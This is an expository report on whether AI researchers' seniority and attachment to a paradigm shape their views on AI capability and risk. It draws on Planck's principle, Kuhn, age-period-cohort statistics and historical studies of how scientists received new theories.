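# Whether career stage and attachment to a paradigm shape AI researchers' views on capability and risk

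## The question and the terms it depends on

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable AI systems are, how soon they will match human experts, and how dangerous they will then be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who thinks it is effectively zero. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. Timelines, meaning forecasts of when a given capability will exist, differ as much. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive in 2027. Field's survey of 111 AI researchers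 and engineers, conducted a year or more earlier, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. In that survey, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, though some of them may have changed their minds since.

People who disagree about AI capability and risk read the same papers and can run most of the same systems, so differences between the people themselves may seem to explain the disagreement. One explanation is that the critics are older, made their names with methods that neural networks have since overtaken, and still defend those methods. The reply is that the people most impressed by AI, whether hopeful or frightened, are young or work for AI companies, have known only a run of successes, and have money and standing that depend on those successes continuing.

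### Four questions

These charges run together four questions that call for different evidence.

One question is whether career stage predicts a researcher's views. Career stage, or seniority, means how far someone is into a career, measured by years since starting a PhD, years in the field, or citations. It is related to age but not the same, since some people enter AI late from physics or neuroscience. A survey can answer this question by comparing the views of respondents at different career stages, but finding a difference would not by itself explain it.

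Does training in a particular approach predict views? Seniority and training overlap, because most people who entered the field in the last ten years learned deep learning and many who entered in the 1980s did not. But the overlap is incomplete. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has built neural networks throughout a career as long as that of almost any of their critics.

Career stage and attachment to a paradigm could correlate with researchers' views without causing them. Students who doubt a method tend not to choose a supervisor who works on it, so the belief may come before the training. Employees of AI companies see systems before the public does, and if they are also younger on average, a difference in information will look like a difference in age.

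Something other than the evidence can help cause a view without making it less likely to be true. Training causes a radiologist to believe that a certain shadow is a tumour, and it makes that belief more reliable. It is also hard to judge a view by the motives of the people who hold it. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suggest that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, may have self-serving reasons for backing calls to slow AI down. They add that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic even so.

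### Planck's principle

Planck's principle, named after the German physicist who began quantum theory, is the idea that scientific opinion changes with the generations. In *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers*, Planck (1949) wrote that a new truth does not win by persuading its opponents. Instead, they "eventually die", and the people who replace them have known the idea from the start. *Quotations Max Planck*, a page at the University of St Andrews, gives a milder version in which opponents "rarely" change their minds. The difference matters for testing the principle, because a few converts would refute the strong version but not the milder one.

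In either version, the principle is a claim about how opinion in a field changes. This can happen by conversion, when members change their views, or by replacement, when members leave and people with different views join. Planck claimed that most change happens by replacement. In his account, the young accept the new idea because they grew up with it. This is a claim about when people trained, and he did not say that ageing makes minds rigid.

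The episode behind the remark fits it rather loosely. Planck had argued that the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one is irreversible, and so differs in kind from the fall of a weight. He could not get a hearing against the authority of Wilhelm Ostwald, Georg Helm and Ernst Mach. His view prevailed, but he gave the credit to Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory and called his own contribution superfluous. Planck was somewhat hostile to that theory at the time. In 1900, in his early forties, he went through something like a conversion himself when he adopted Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability to explain his own radiation law. He gave no count in his autobiography of who changed sides and who died unpersuaded, but historians and economists have since made such counts for several theories.

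The principle is also harder to apply to a dispute that is still open. Planck was looking back at how a new *truth* had won acceptance, but familiarity would help a false idea spread just as well. If younger researchers take an idea for granted, that is a reason to expect it to spread, but the principle gives no way to tell whether the idea is true.

### Paradigms, symbolic AI and connectionism

Thomas Kuhn gave the word "paradigm" its present use in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He defined paradigms as recognised achievements that for a time supply "model problems and solutions to a community of practitioners". In a 1970 postscript he admitted to using the word in two senses. The broad sense covers all the beliefs, values and techniques that members of a scientific community share, and the narrow sense covers only one part of these, the worked solutions that students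 learn to imitate. In this report, the word means a shared set of methods, model results and assumptions that guides research in a field.

Scientists pass on a paradigm through training. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains that, in Kuhn's view, ordinary research progresses only if scientists are strongly committed to what they share, so scientific education has to instil that commitment. Kuhn observed that innovators are usually either very young or new to the field, which could include a fifty-year-old newcomer, and that the old approach has less hold on them. He quoted Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die, along with a similar one by Darwin, but he did not accept that a field changes only this way. He thought most scientists can be won over, although some, particularly older ones, hold out indefinitely.

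Kuhn also did not regard resistance as a breach of scientific standards. Confidence that an approach will eventually solve its outstanding problems keeps people working on hard ones. This report therefore distinguishes commitment to a paradigm from *paradigm attachment*, which means holding a belief more firmly than the evidence warrants because one's training, work or standing depends on a paradigm. Commitment is easy to observe, but establishing attachment also requires showing what the evidence warranted at the time.

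AI has had two main paradigms. Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and logical inference. A programmer, often working with an expert, writes the system's knowledge in a formal language. For example, the programmer might record that a drug is a penicillin, that a patient is allergic to penicillins, and that no patient should receive a drug they are allergic to. A separate procedure applies the rules to the facts and derives that this patient should not receive the drug. Theorem provers and the medical "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s worked this way. Anyone can inspect the steps, and a rule about all drugs also covers drugs added later. But a person has to supply the knowledge, and nobody has managed to write rules for much of what people do easily, such as recognising a face.

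Connectionism, the approach of neural networks, starts from simple units that learn from data. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function to other units. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It compares the network's output with the desired one, shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. What the network has learned is spread across its weights, where it is hard to read. Deep learning, the modern form, uses many layers of units. The language models behind today's chatbots are deep networks that were first trained to predict the next piece of text. Such networks have tended to improve with more data and computing power, but it is often hard to say why one gave a particular answer or where it will fail. Many systems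 combine neural networks with hand-written rules, as when a network proposes the steps of a proof and a logical checker verifies them.

Kuhn's account fits AI imperfectly. He thought that rival schools were rare in the natural sciences and that their competition was usually short, whereas symbolic AI and connectionism have coexisted for decades. His 1970 postscript does allow that competing schools each have their own paradigm. His observation that such schools disagree about which problems a good theory has to solve applies well to AI. A researcher from the symbolic school may ask whether a system reasons reliably about cases unlike any it has encountered, while one trained in deep learning may ask how quickly errors fall as networks grow. The two can draw different estimates of a system's abilities from the same test score without either making a logical error.

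### Age, cohort and period effects

A survey that finds senior researchers more sceptical than junior ones does not by itself show why they differ. Social scientists distinguish between age, period and cohort effects, which *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) illustrates with examples from health. Age effects come with getting older, such as declining heart function. Period effects come from events that affect everyone at once, such as a war. Cohort effects stay with one generation for life. For example, people whose mothers were pregnant with them during the Dutch famine of 1944–45 had worse health decades later. For researchers, career length corresponds to age, and a birth cohort corresponds to a *training cohort*, the people who entered the field at about the same time and learned the same methods.

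The three are tied together by arithmetic. The year of the survey minus the year in which a person began training equals the length of that person's career, so anyone who knows two of these numbers knows the third. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, set out what follows. Write a person's answer as

*Y* = μ + α*A* + π*P* + γ*C*,

where *A* is career length, *P* the year of the survey, *C* the year training began, and α, π and γ the effect of one more year of each. In a single survey *P* is the same for everybody, and *C* is just *P* − *A*. Each extra year of career therefore goes with a change in the answer of α − γ. The survey measures that difference and gives no way to split it.

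An invented example shows why it matters to separate the effect of years in the field (α) from the effect of starting year (γ). Suppose that in 2026 researchers rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence that present methods will lead to human-level AI. Those who began training in 1996 average 40, and those who began in 2016 average 60. One explanation is that confidence falls by a point with each year in the field, whenever the person trained (α = −1, γ = 0). Another is that people keep the outlook they trained with, and each later starting year adds a point (α = 0, γ = 1). Both explanations give α − γ = −1 and match the 2026 survey exactly. If no outside events intervene, they predict different averages for the same two groups ten years later.

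| Began training | Average in 2026 | 2036, if experience breeds doubt | 2036, if people keep their first outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 2016 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 2026 | not yet in the field | 60 | 70 |

If researchers grow more sceptical with experience, today's juniors will too, and the field's overall view will stay the same as long as its mix of ages does. If researchers instead keep the views they started with, the field will grow more confident as its senior members retire, even though nobody changes their mind. Only the second account is Planck's. On the first account, the seniors may have learned something that juniors have yet to learn, while on the second they may just be repeating what they believed early in their careers.

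A second survey would help less than the table suggests. Even if the 2036 results matched the last column, a defender of the experience account could say that doubt grew by a point a year while impressive new systems raised everyone's confidence by a point a year. The two changes would cancel for each person, giving the same predicted figures. That reply can't be dismissed in AI, where the release of a single product can shift opinion across the field.

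Researchers on ageing and generations have partial remedies. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* recommends data from many years, ideally at least 50, and a statistical model whose assumptions a reader can examine. Pew applied this approach to nearly 60 years of US census surveys to study why young adults today marry less and move house less than earlier generations did at the same age. It attributed the gap in marriage to differences between generations and the gap in moving to other factors. Comparable surveys of AI researchers cover only about a decade.

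Another remedy is to measure directly what the date of training stands for, such as the methods a researcher learned. Two people who both began in 1996 may have learned different methods, and a record of what each studied and published can show this. Bijlsma and colleagues warn that this approach gives biased answers when the measured factors capture only part of the effect. It does at least come closer to testing the charge that critics of AI face, which is more about outdated methods than about age.

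People can choose to leave a research field, a complication that birth cohorts mostly lack. If the most confident members of the 1996 cohort left to found companies and dropped out of academic surveys, the remaining senior researchers would look more sceptical as a group even though nobody had changed their mind.

### Capability and risk

People who make the charges about age and training also tend to treat "sceptic" as a single position. But a person can doubt that AI will soon be very capable and still worry about it, or expect very capable AI and feel calm. The main surveys define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they call results as bad as human extinction "extremely bad" outcomes. The chance that HLMI leads to such an outcome is the chance that HLMI is developed multiplied by the chance of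 an extremely bad outcome if it is. A researcher who puts these at 90% and 5% gets a risk of 4.5%. One who puts them at 30% and 50% is far more sceptical about capability but gets a risk of 15%.

Researchers' views on capability and risk also differ in practice. In Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI, yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least about half of the respondents must therefore have agreed with the second statement but not the first. The percentages are at best a rough guide to the profession, because the sample was small, about one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme with which Field was affiliated. Concern can also be mild. Since 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, at least a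 fifth of the sample must have agreed with that and also agreed that researchers should be concerned.

Views on policy are distinct from views on capability and risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Someone might give that answer because they worry about extinction, jobs or surveillance, even if they expect no machine to match a human expert for decades.

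## Theories of why training and seniority might shape belief

Economists, sociologists and historians have described several processes that could cause senior AI researchers to expect less from AI than junior ones do, mostly while studying other sciences. Some would affect anyone with a long career, some only people trained in a method that is in decline, and some mainly the young, so evidence about which researchers expect more or less from AI can help tell the processes apart.

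### Invested skill

Researchers spend years learning a method, and much of what they learn has little use outside it. Someone who builds expert systems knows how to draw rules out of a specialist and keep thousands of them consistent. If a network trained on examples does the same job better, that knowledge loses most of its value.

Retraining also takes time away from research, and older researchers have fewer years left to make up for it. Suppose that learning a new method takes two years, during which a researcher produces nothing, and then raises their output by a tenth. Making up for the two lost years would take twenty years of higher output. Switching is therefore worthwhile for a researcher with thirty working years left but not for one with ten, even if they agree about which method is better.

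The skills researchers have invested in explain what they work on more directly than what they believe. According to a review of research on age and science on the blog Nintil, older scientists are probably not especially slow to accept that a central belief of their field has been overturned, but they may be slower to notice how much they could do with a method they have never used.

People who decide against retraining may also persuade themselves that the new method is no good. Mercier (2014), in *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*, recounts Kuhn's view that established scientists have an incentive to do this, because accepting a new theory can mean throwing away a life's work. However, Bramoullé and Saint-Paul, in *Research Cycles*, built a mathematical model of scientists who care about their reputation and found that this concern tends to favour innovation.

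If invested skill shapes belief, a researcher who has spent forty years on neural networks has as much reason to overrate them as one who has spent forty years on symbolic AI has to underrate them.

### Social position

The sociologist Bernard Barber wrote about scientists' resistance to discovery in a 1961 article in *Science*. According to Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Barber pointed out that this resistance clashes with open-mindedness, one of science's strongest values. Barber traced resistance partly to scientists' existing ideas and partly to their social position. In his account, scientists were slower to accept discoveries by people of lower standing, outsiders to their specialism and the young.

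*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) summarises the sociologist Robert Merton's account, in which scientists rise in the hierarchy of their community and collect more of its rewards as they get older. Scientists also acquire commitments over their careers. After a change in library cataloguing moved some journals, younger scientists were more likely than older ones to cite journals unfamiliar to them. *Serendipity in Science* (2023) suggests that this is because the younger scientists had fewer established partnerships to maintain.

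Campanario collected cases in which future Nobel laureates met resistance, in 19 cases from the scientific community and in 24 from journal editors or referees. Several cases concerned the boundaries of a specialism. A biochemical journal rejected Arne Tiselius's paper on separating proteins with an electric field, apparently because it was too "physical". Enzyme specialists were outraged when Thomas Cech used the word "catalysis" to describe what he had found RNA doing. But the collection contains only ideas that turned out to be right, so it leaves out any wrong ideas that referees rejected for the same reasons.

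Even a slight bias towards one's own school can decide which paradigm a field ends up with. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field with two paradigms, one of which describes the world better, though nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students, who keep their adviser's paradigm for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure, and favours candidates who share their paradigm.

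Let α be the probability that an unbiased evaluator turns down a candidate from the better paradigm, and β the probability that one accepts a candidate from the worse paradigm. Bias raises or lowers these probabilities by a proportion ε, depending on which school the evaluator belongs to. The better paradigm gains ground only if its share of tenured scientists is above

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))].

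In an invented example, unbiased evaluators would give tenure to 50% of candidates from the better paradigm (α = 0.5) and 40% of those from the worse one (β = 0.4), but actual evaluators have a 20% bias toward their own paradigm (ε = 0.2). The better paradigm then prevails only if it starts with more than about 22% of tenured scientists. If it starts with only a tenth of them, its candidates get tenure 42% of the time, compared with 46% for their rivals, and it gradually dies out. Without the bias, it would always prevail eventually. It would also prevail despite the bias if evaluators were good enough at telling strong work from weak.

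Akerlof and Michaillat assume that nobody changes paradigm after training, which goes further than Kuhn did. Their model therefore shows what would follow if Planck were right, but isn't evidence that he was. They also assume that both sides are equally biased, so a new majority, such as deep learning researchers in AI, can shut out good work as easily as an old one.

If position is what matters, resistance should rise with rank more than with years. An obscure sixty-year-old has little standing to protect.

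### Motivated reasoning and expertise

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence partly by whether one wants its conclusion to be true, and honest people do it too. Suppose a researcher reads ten studies that favour a new method and ten that count against it, and four in each group have a serious flaw that only a close reading would reveal. A researcher who dislikes the method and reads only the favourable studies closely will reject four of them and accept all ten of the others. Each rejection is justified, but the evidence will seem to count against the method when it is evenly balanced. Expertise can make this worse, because experts are better at finding flaws.

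Expertise may also make people less flexible even when they have nothing at stake. Nintil's review concludes that fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, starts to decline in people's thirties. Veterans can make up for this by comparing a new problem with the many they have seen, but they may then dismiss an idea that resembles none of them. The lecture slides *obstructions to new ideas* propose that a scientist's picture of the field matures early, perhaps by age 30, much as a first language does, and that new ideas fall outside it almost by definition. Most new ideas are also wrong or unimportant, as the slides acknowledge, so a scientist who dismisses them will usually be right, but will be wrong about the few that change a field.

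A study of 12.5 million scientists by Haochuan Cui, Lingfei Wu and colleagues provides some evidence that early training has a lasting effect. The paper that a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's own first paper, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news service. But Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, a critique of the study, that people cite papers for many reasons. A researcher may keep citing the paper that introduced a technique long after they stop believing the paper's claims.

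Motivated reasoning should make senior researchers resist only unwelcome ideas, while a loss of flexibility should make them slow to accept any unfamiliar idea, even one that would raise the value of their own work. People who enter AI at fifty can help show whether expertise or ageing causes the inflexibility. If expertise does, these newcomers should be as open to new ideas about AI as students are.

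### Selection

People may also choose a field because of what they already believe. In Besancenot and Dogguy (2011), in *Paradigm Shift*, each new researcher picks one of two paradigms for life, weighing a personal taste for the work against the rewards. The reward for working in a paradigm at any moment is

ω = *m* × *N* × *Q*,

where *N* is the share of all researchers who work in it, *Q* is the number of papers each of them publishes, and *m* reflects any special funding. With equal funding and equal output per person, a paradigm with 80% of the researchers pays four times as well as a rival with 20%. The smaller one survives anyway, because some newcomers like it enough to accept less. No part of the formula measures whether a paradigm is correct.

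Researchers' beliefs may differ because of who chooses to enter a field. An unpopular field attracts mostly people who believe in it, while a popular one also attracts people who want the rewards. Senior researchers who took up neural networks when they were out of fashion should therefore believe in them more firmly than those who joined during the boom. Selection would also lead people who work on catastrophic risk from AI to rate it higher than other researchers do, even if the work itself had changed nobody's mind.

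The timing of differences in belief can distinguish selection from training. If selection is responsible, the differences should exist by the first day of a PhD and not widen much afterwards.

### Rival standards of evidence

Kuhn called competing paradigms *incommensurable*, meaning that they lack a common measure, so each side's arguments tend to assume something that the other side disputes. For example, he observed that rival schools disagree about which problems a theory has to solve.

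One of his examples was the eighteenth-century theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. The theory also explained why metals have more in common with each other than their ores do, since it held that all metals contain phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen-based chemistry accounted much better for changes in weight during burning, but it lacked this explanation of the metals. Chemists who saw explaining such similarities as a central task of their science lost something by switching.

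In a later essay, Kuhn listed values that scientists share, including accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He attributed much of their disagreement to how they weigh and apply these values, and did not conclude that the choice between paradigms is arbitrary. If differing standards explain the divisions among AI researchers, seniority should not affect the views of people who trained in the same school.

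### Different experience and different priors

Senior and junior researchers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Mercier argues that sixteenth-century scholars had good reasons to reject Copernicus's sun-centred system. It fitted the data little better than its rivals, and Copernicus could not explain why nobody feels the Earth move. The system quickly gained supporters once Kepler and Galileo had dealt with such problems.

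In AI, people of different ages have seen different things. Researchers who were working in the late 1980s, for example, watched the enthusiasm for expert systems collapse. Imagine a researcher who has seen nine promised breakthroughs fail and one succeed. She might reasonably put the odds on the next one at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A colleague who entered the field later and has seen nine succeed and one fail might put them at 9 to 1, or 90%. These starting estimates are their *priors*. Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

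new odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false).

Suppose both now see a result that is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds rise to 5 to 9, or about 36%, and his to 45 to 1, or about 98%. Neither has reasoned badly. They used the same rule and agreed on the strength of the evidence, but they are still about 62 percentage points apart.

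More evidence of this kind would bring their views closer. After three such results, each independent of the others, she would be at 93% and he at 99.9%. Their views would not converge this way if they disagreed about standards of evidence. Suppose two other researchers both start at even odds. One thinks each result is five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The other thinks it is equally likely either way, perhaps because the system could have seen the test questions during training. After three results, the first is at 99% and the second is still at 50%.

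Different experience can justify only some disagreement, because people can share what they have seen. If two colleagues had seen ten successes and ten failures between them, both should start from even odds after pooling their cases. They could reasonably keep disagreeing only if they also differed on something else, such as whether the failure of expert systems is a fair guide to the future of neural networks.

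### Pressures on the young

Junior researchers can also be biased, often towards the method that currently dominates. Someone who started a PhD after deep learning succeeded may know that earlier methods disappointed people without knowing how convincing those methods once looked. A student halfway through a thesis on language models also has few other skills to offer an employer, and would have a lot to lose by deciding that the subject is a dead end.

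Public dissent also carries career risks, which are smaller for a professor with a permanent post than for a student looking for a first job. Most scientists train and work within current paradigms and have little career incentive to examine unconventional ideas, according to *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, which draws on contacts with dozens of dissident physicists. In Besancenot and Dogguy's model, the rewards for using the dominant method grow as more researchers adopt it. They also describe a model by William Brock and Steven Durlauf in which scientists give extra weight to theories that most of their colleagues accept. Research fads can also emerge in Bramoullé and Saint-Paul's model.

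Students may also feel pressure to agree with their supervisors. Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, reports that Cui and colleagues found that young scientists faced pressure to adopt older ideas. Senior scientists influenced what their collaborators cited, and reviewers could steer authors towards familiar work. Under such pressure, students would become more confident about AI if their supervisor were a deep-learning enthusiast and less confident if their supervisor were a sceptic. This would hide differences between generations and widen differences between laboratories. If students are only pretending to agree, their answers to an anonymous survey should differ from the views they express openly.

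### What each mechanism predicts

In the table, the predictions about seniority compare people with similar training, and the predictions about training compare people at similar career stages.

| Mechanism | Prediction about seniority | Prediction about training | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested skill | Longer careers make people more loyal to their own method, old or new | People whose skills a new method replaces doubt it most | Those with most to lose accept the new method as readily as others |
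| Social position | Resistance rises with rank more than with years | People resist ideas from outside their own school most | Eminent and obscure researchers of the same age respond alike |
| Motivated reasoning | Seniors are more biased only if they have more at stake | People look hardest for flaws in results that threaten their own method | People check welcome and unwelcome results equally strictly |
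| Loss of flexibility with expertise | More years in the field mean slower acceptance of any unfamiliar idea | Training matters only by making some ideas more familiar | Veterans accept unfamiliar ideas as quickly as newcomers |
| Selection | People who joined when an approach was unpopular believe in it most | Differences between schools exist before training begins | Entrants to different schools start with similar views and then diverge |
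| Rival standards of evidence | No difference | Schools accept the same results but draw different conclusions | Schools agree beforehand on what a result would show |
| Different experience | People who lived through failed booms are more doubtful | Schools differ only if they saw different successes and failures | The gap remains after both groups consider the same record and new results |
| Dependence on the current method | Juniors are more confident than people with secure posts | Confidence is highest among people trained only in the dominant method | Juniors with good alternatives are just as confident |
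| Pressure to agree with supervisors | Juniors and seniors in the same laboratory hold similar views | Juniors' views differ from one laboratory to another | Students agree with their own supervisors no more than with other seniors |

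## Historical studies of how scientists of different ages received new theories

Darwin and Lavoisier both expected young scientists to accept their theories most readily. Darwin looked with confidence to "young and rising naturalists", and Lavoisier thought that people who had long seen nature in one way would struggle to accept new ideas. Since the 1970s, several researchers have tested such predictions by listing scientists who were working when a theory appeared, reading what each of them wrote to work out when they accepted it, and comparing the ages of those who did so early, late or never. Because these studies follow named individuals, they can show how much of a shift in opinion came from individual scientists changing their minds.

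### Darwin's theory

Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978), in *Planck's Principle*, followed 67 British scientists through the ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. By 1869, 50 of them had accepted that species evolve. The average age was 39.6 for those 50 and 48.1 for the other 17. Among the scientists who accepted evolution, age made no difference to how soon they did so.

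Three-quarters of these scientists therefore changed or made up their minds within a decade. This is hard to reconcile even with Planck's milder claim that opponents rarely change their minds, although some of the 50 may have been undecided rather than opposed in 1859.

Age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. That is compatible with a gap of 8.5 years if ages varied widely within both groups. For example, if the standard deviation was 12 years in each group, the gap would account for about 9% of the variation. A tenth of the variation can still be a noticeable difference, such as 88% of the younger half of the sample accepting evolution and 61% of the older half. But since most people in both halves would have accepted it, someone guessing from age alone would guess "accepted" for everyone.

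*Planck's Principle Revisited* (Levin, Stephan and Walker, 1995) tracked the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence on acceptance, according to Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age*. Samples this small cannot reliably distinguish a modest effect from none. If the spread of ages was again 12 years, the 8.5-year gap measured in the earlier study could plausibly reflect a true gap of anywhere from about 2 to 15 years.

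The results also depend on what counts as acceptance. Larson writes that virtually every biologist accepted evolution by 1880, but that natural selection, Darwin's explanation of it, gradually lost support to other explanations in the late nineteenth century. A scientist could therefore accept evolution but reject natural selection. Similarly, an AI researcher can accept that neural networks have done far more than their critics expected and still doubt that they will lead to human-level AI.

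### Cliometrics

Some economic historians adopted a new method, cliometrics, which uses statistics and economic theory to study the past. Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, recorded people's birth years and PhD years and classified each person as a cliometrician or not. He stopped at 117 people, a cutoff he acknowledged was arbitrary. In a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the link between birth year and being a cliometrician was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so strong. But birth year again explained less than 10% of the variation.

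This case is close to a test of the invested-skill theory, because a historian had to learn new techniques to become a cliometrician. Diamond found the effect these theories seem to imply, but it was small. His measure reflects practice better than belief, since a historian may think highly of statistical methods without ever learning them. Because he classified each person only once, he could not separate the effects of ageing from those of training, a limitation his study shares with any single survey.

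He also tried to test the principle on marginal utility theory, which explains the value of a good by the benefit of having one more unit of it, but he doubted the test's value. He had trouble establishing when each economist had accepted the theory, and the sample was small. It also included no older economists who might have resisted, since its members were only 4 to 34 years old when the theory appeared in 1871.

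### Why senior scientists may lead at first

A single figure for the effect of age can hide a change over time. McCann's study of the chemical revolution covered scientific papers written between 1760 and 1795, when chemists gave up phlogiston for Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Over the whole period, younger authors were more likely to use the oxygen theory. But the earliest converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists took the lead only after 1785, when conversion was well under way. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* describes the received view that the switch was rather sudden and nearly unanimous. If so, most of the switch must have come from chemists changing their minds.

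McCann also argued that the rising average age of British scientists slowed acceptance of the new theory among scientists of every age. A researcher's views may therefore depend on their colleagues' ages as well as their own.

*Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (Messeri, 1988) explains such patterns by the professional risk of adopting a theory. At first, most of the field regards the theory as controversial or even beyond serious discussion, and supporting it can damage a career. At this stage, scientists' ability to take that risk matters more than their inclination to support the theory, so senior scientists, who risk less by dissenting, are more likely to adopt it. Once the theory has become respectable or has a large following, supporting it carries little risk. Inclination then matters most, and Messeri expected this to make younger scientists more likely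 to adopt the theory.

An invented example shows how the lead can change hands even if young scientists find the theory more convincing throughout.

| Stage and group | Privately persuaded | Share of these who can afford to say so | Open supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, senior | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Risky, junior | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Respectable, senior | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Respectable, junior | 80% | 100% | 80% |

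Juniors were twice as likely as seniors to believe the theory, but a historian who read only work published during the risky stage would conclude that seniors were more open to it.

Messeri tested his explanation on plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of large plates that slowly move. Earth scientists had almost universally rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, and in the early 1960s only Harry Hess and a few other distinguished scientists in North America argued that continents move. Discoveries in 1966 and 1967 persuaded many geologists. Even in the late 1960s, however, the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys and a colleague advised a young Cambridge lecturer to abandon the idea, warning that it would ruin his career. By the early 1970s, the great majority of earth scientists had adopted plate tectonics.

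Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists active in relevant research. He counted each scientist as accepting the theory from the year they began to work on the assumption that continents move. He measured age by length of career and controlled for research interests and professional eminence, which he presented as an advance on earlier studies.

Scientists who had adopted the new view by 1963 were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not. For those who adopted it in 1964, the gap was 23 years. The gap narrowed from 1966 and then reversed. Fischer's summary of the study, that older geologists accepted plate tectonics before younger ones, describes only the first stage.

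The early figures are averages over few adopters, so a few people could have changed them a lot. Senior scientists may also have had more chances to write about the Earth as a whole, or may have heard about new measurements sooner, and either could produce a similar gap. McCann's results also fit Messeri's explanation, but Messeri already knew them when he proposed it, so only the plate tectonics study is a new test of it.

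Where scientists worked also mattered. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* reports that after a 1926 symposium the case against continental drift seemed settled in North America, while some scientists in Europe, and a larger share in its colonies and former colonies, took the theory seriously. The historian Henry Frankel attributes the split to differences in local geology. Messeri avoided this complication by studying only North Americans, but senior scientists may not have led in accepting drift in places where it was less disreputable.

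There is some evidence on how much working on a disreputable subject can harm a scientist's career. Some researchers once believed they had found a new form of water, called polywater, which turned out to be water containing impurities. Diamond (2009), in *The Career Consequences of a Mistaken Research Project*, found that scientists who wrote about polywater later received fewer citations than those who never did. He valued the loss at roughly $13,000 to $19,000 over a lifetime. Even those who wrote against polywater lost citations, so the penalty was not simply for believing in it. The loss seems too small to explain much caution, but junior scientists may have feared a larger one.

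### What this predicts for a field in mid-change

If Messeri is right, the ages of an idea's public supporters depend on how risky it is to support the idea openly. While the idea is disreputable, established researchers should be over-represented among its public advocates, and an anonymous survey should find more support among junior researchers than appears in their publications. One way to test this is to look at records of who took up neural networks while they were out of favour.

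On Messeri's account, juniors should adopt the idea fastest once striking results make it respectable. Among the earth scientists, a gap of 23 years began to narrow within about two years. Two surveys of a fast-changing field could therefore find opposite age differences only a few years apart. The earlier formula for age, period and cohort effects cannot represent such a reversal, because it assumes an extra year of career has the same effect at every date.

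Once the new idea is widely accepted, doubting it becomes risky, and established researchers should again be over-represented among its open critics. A sixty-year-old critic of deep learning may therefore be one of the last defenders of an older method or one of the first people to notice a fault in the new one. The critic's age doesn't show which, but their earlier work might. Someone who used deep learning successfully for years before doubting it looks less like a holdout than someone who never accepted it.

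The same reasoning applies to warnings about catastrophic risk from AI. Where colleagues consider such warnings embarrassing, mostly people with secure reputations will give them publicly. Where the warnings are respectable or help people find jobs, more of the people giving them should be young. In both cases, their ages would not show how convincing each generation finds the arguments.

### Sulloway's larger sample

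In *Born to Rebel* (1996), the historian of science Frank Sulloway made much broader claims, chiefly that children born later in a family are more likely to support radical ideas. Boynton's *The Birth of an Idea* reports that Sulloway analysed 3,890 scientists who took part in 28 scientific revolutions. More than a hundred historians helped him gather information about participants in many of the events and rate their positions. In an interview with Edge, Sulloway named birth order as the best single predictor of radicalism, followed by social attitudes and age.

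Sulloway, in *Openness to Scientific Innovation*, treats openness to new ways of thinking as a basic feature of personality. The age effect in his data is larger than in most of the smaller studies. Scientists younger than the sample average were 1.6 times as likely as older ones to support an innovation, and supporters were on average 14.6 years younger than opponents.

The averages combine disputes that differed widely. The correlation between age and support was −0.50 for Freud's psychoanalysis, which younger people viewed much more favourably, so age accounted for a quarter of the variation in support. The correlation was +0.09 for the attempts of nineteenth-century vitalists to refute the idea that living things arise spontaneously from lifeless matter. Vitalists thought that life depends on a special force. Older scientists leaned slightly towards the vitalists, but with 43 people in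 the sample the figure is indistinguishable from zero.

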